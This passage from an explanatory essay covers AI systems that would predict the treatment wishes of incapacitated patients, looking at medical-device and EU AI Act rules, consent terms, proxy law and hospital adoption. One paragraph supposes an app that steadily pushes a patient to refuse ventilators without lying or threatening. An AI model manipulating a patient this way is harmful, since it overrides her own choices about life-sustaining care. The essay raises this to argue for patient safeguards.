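### Which rules would govern the software

Regulators might not treat a preference predictor as a medical device. Under both US and EU law, the classification depends on whether the maker intends the product for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. A predictor instead estimates what a patient wants, although its estimate could determine whether doctors treat her.

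US law also exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, as long as the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Marchegiani's retriever, which would show a patient's actual messages, fits that condition better than a fine-tuned P4 whose reasoning nobody can trace. The exemption covers tools for health professionals, so an app for relatives would not qualify. Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), although several states had regulated its use in clinical decisions.

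The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, or because its use appears on a list in the Act. That list includes emergency patient triage but does not name preference prediction.

The Act's high-risk duties have been postponed. In May 2026, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement to amend the Act before most of it took effect that August. The amendments entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the listed uses and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

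A developer whose predictor counted as a high-risk device would therefore have until August 2028 to comply. If regulators decided that the predictor was neither a device nor a listed use, the developer's main duty under the AI Act might be to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, even though the software could help decide whether someone lives. The developer could still be liable for defects, including those caused by updates it controls, because new EU product liability rules explicitly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

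### What a person would need to consent to

Under the Uniform Act, Irene could appoint a human proxy only if she recognised the person and understood the general nature of their relationship. This test works well for a niece she has known for 30 years but badly for software, because a company can replace the underlying model while keeping the name and voice, so consent to be represented by a system would have to cover much more.

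A human proxy can obtain a patient's medical records and agree to share them, and the patient can grant that access before she loses capacity. An AI system has no such right, so Irene would need to list the records and messages it may read. She should also decide whether her niece can add sources later or cut off the system's access, since a surrogate who controls the data could otherwise disable it.

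She would also need to know who owns the system and who pays for it. The Act generally bars a nursing home's owners and staff from being proxies for residents who aren't their relatives. The drafters explain that residents depend heavily on the home, so a proxy should be independent of the home. An AI system run by the home would raise the same concern, but the rule was written for human proxies and does not mention insurers or software companies. A consent form should therefore name anyone who would save money if Irene refused treatment, and state what happens to her record if the company is sold.

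Updates to the system need their own terms. Irene could answer practice cases while she has capacity, and the developer could run each new version on them. If the system's answer changed, she could say which was right. Once she lost capacity, nobody could settle such a difference for her, so the hospital should either keep the version she approved or rely only on her recorded words. She would need to agree to one of these in advance.

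The Act prohibits intentionally falsifying a directive, or concealing or deleting one to frustrate the patient's wishes. The patient or her estate can sue for at least $25,000, though each state may change that figure. The prohibition would not cover an update that accidentally turned "two weeks" into "a few weeks", so the family would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law. Clinicians may also assume that a directive is genuine unless they have good cause to doubt it, so they would probably follow the altered version. Irene could guard against this by keeping a certified paper copy, which the Act allows for electronic directives.

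Persuasion is harder to deal with. The Act forbids people to coerce someone into a directive or obtain one by fraud, but its drafters deliberately left out "undue influence" because they considered the idea too subjective and feared that people would use it to attack unconventional relationships and choices. That worry is sensible for human families, but the omission means that an app might break none of these rules if it steadily pressed Irene to refuse ventilators without lying to her or threatening her. She should at least be able to see how the system tries to influence her, and to forbid it.

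Finally, Irene needs a way to dismiss the system after she has lost capacity. Under the Uniform Act, even a patient who lacks the capacity to write a directive can reject a relative as her default surrogate by making her wish clear, in words or otherwise. If Irene became upset whenever a system spoke for her, staff should likewise be able to treat her distress as a rejection and turn it off. Her earlier instructions could stay on file, since rejecting the system does not necessarily revoke them.

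### Can someone delegate this responsibility to a machine?

Many doctors and ethicists think people must remain responsible for life-and-death decisions. Georg Starke, who helped build the Swiss predictor, told Belanger that "AI will not absolve us from making difficult ethical decisions". Robert Truog said he would want his wife, or someone else who knew him well, to decide for him.

This argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. If a human proxy refuses a ventilator, doctors can ask her why, relatives can argue with her, and a court can disqualify her if she endangers the patient. She also has a duty of loyalty to the patient, whereas an AI system cannot owe anyone a duty, and its owner may be a company that knows nothing about the patient.

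But it is the patient's life, and the law already lets her take risks with it. She may appoint a careless brother, and he won't be liable for an unreasonable decision he made in good faith. If she may appoint him, it is hard to explain why she can't choose a system that she has tested for ten years. Because the law protects human proxies who act in good faith, they also answer for their mistakes less often than the argument about responsibility suggests.

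The reply is strong, but it leaves out the other people involved. A binding AI decision would require a doctor to turn off a ventilator when no human had judged that the patient would want this. Irene's right to choose her representative doesn't clearly include a right to demand that of her doctor. She can also get most of what she wants without making the AI's decision binding, by giving her own instructions and requiring her surrogate to consider the system's record.

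Her case is strongest if she has no surrogate and faces a decision her instructions don't cover. Even then, a legislature could give her AI advocate the standing of an English mental capacity advocate, whose report doctors must consider. That would respect her choice of representative and still leave a person responsible for the outcome.

### Whether hospitals use such systems

In October 2025, experts told Belanger that no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate. A spokesperson said that Ahmad's system in Seattle would need to pass a multi-stage review before launch. Ahmad hoped to test his models at University of Washington sites over the next five years, but he thought use with patients might be more than a decade away, if it ever came. He wanted any disputed output to trigger an ethics review.

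Work published in 2026 was still some way from producing a system to represent incapacitated patients, and Earp and colleagues had not finished their prototype as of April that year.

Hospitals may also decide that they don't need an AI system. Teva Brender, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, pointed out to Belanger that good clinicians already ask families who the patient was and what gave her life meaning. Emily Moin, the intensive care doctor, worried that a doctor who has 24 critically ill patients to see in a day and a relative who is reluctant to talk might both accept a model's answer as a shortcut. Both can already ask a general chatbot without a hospital's approval.
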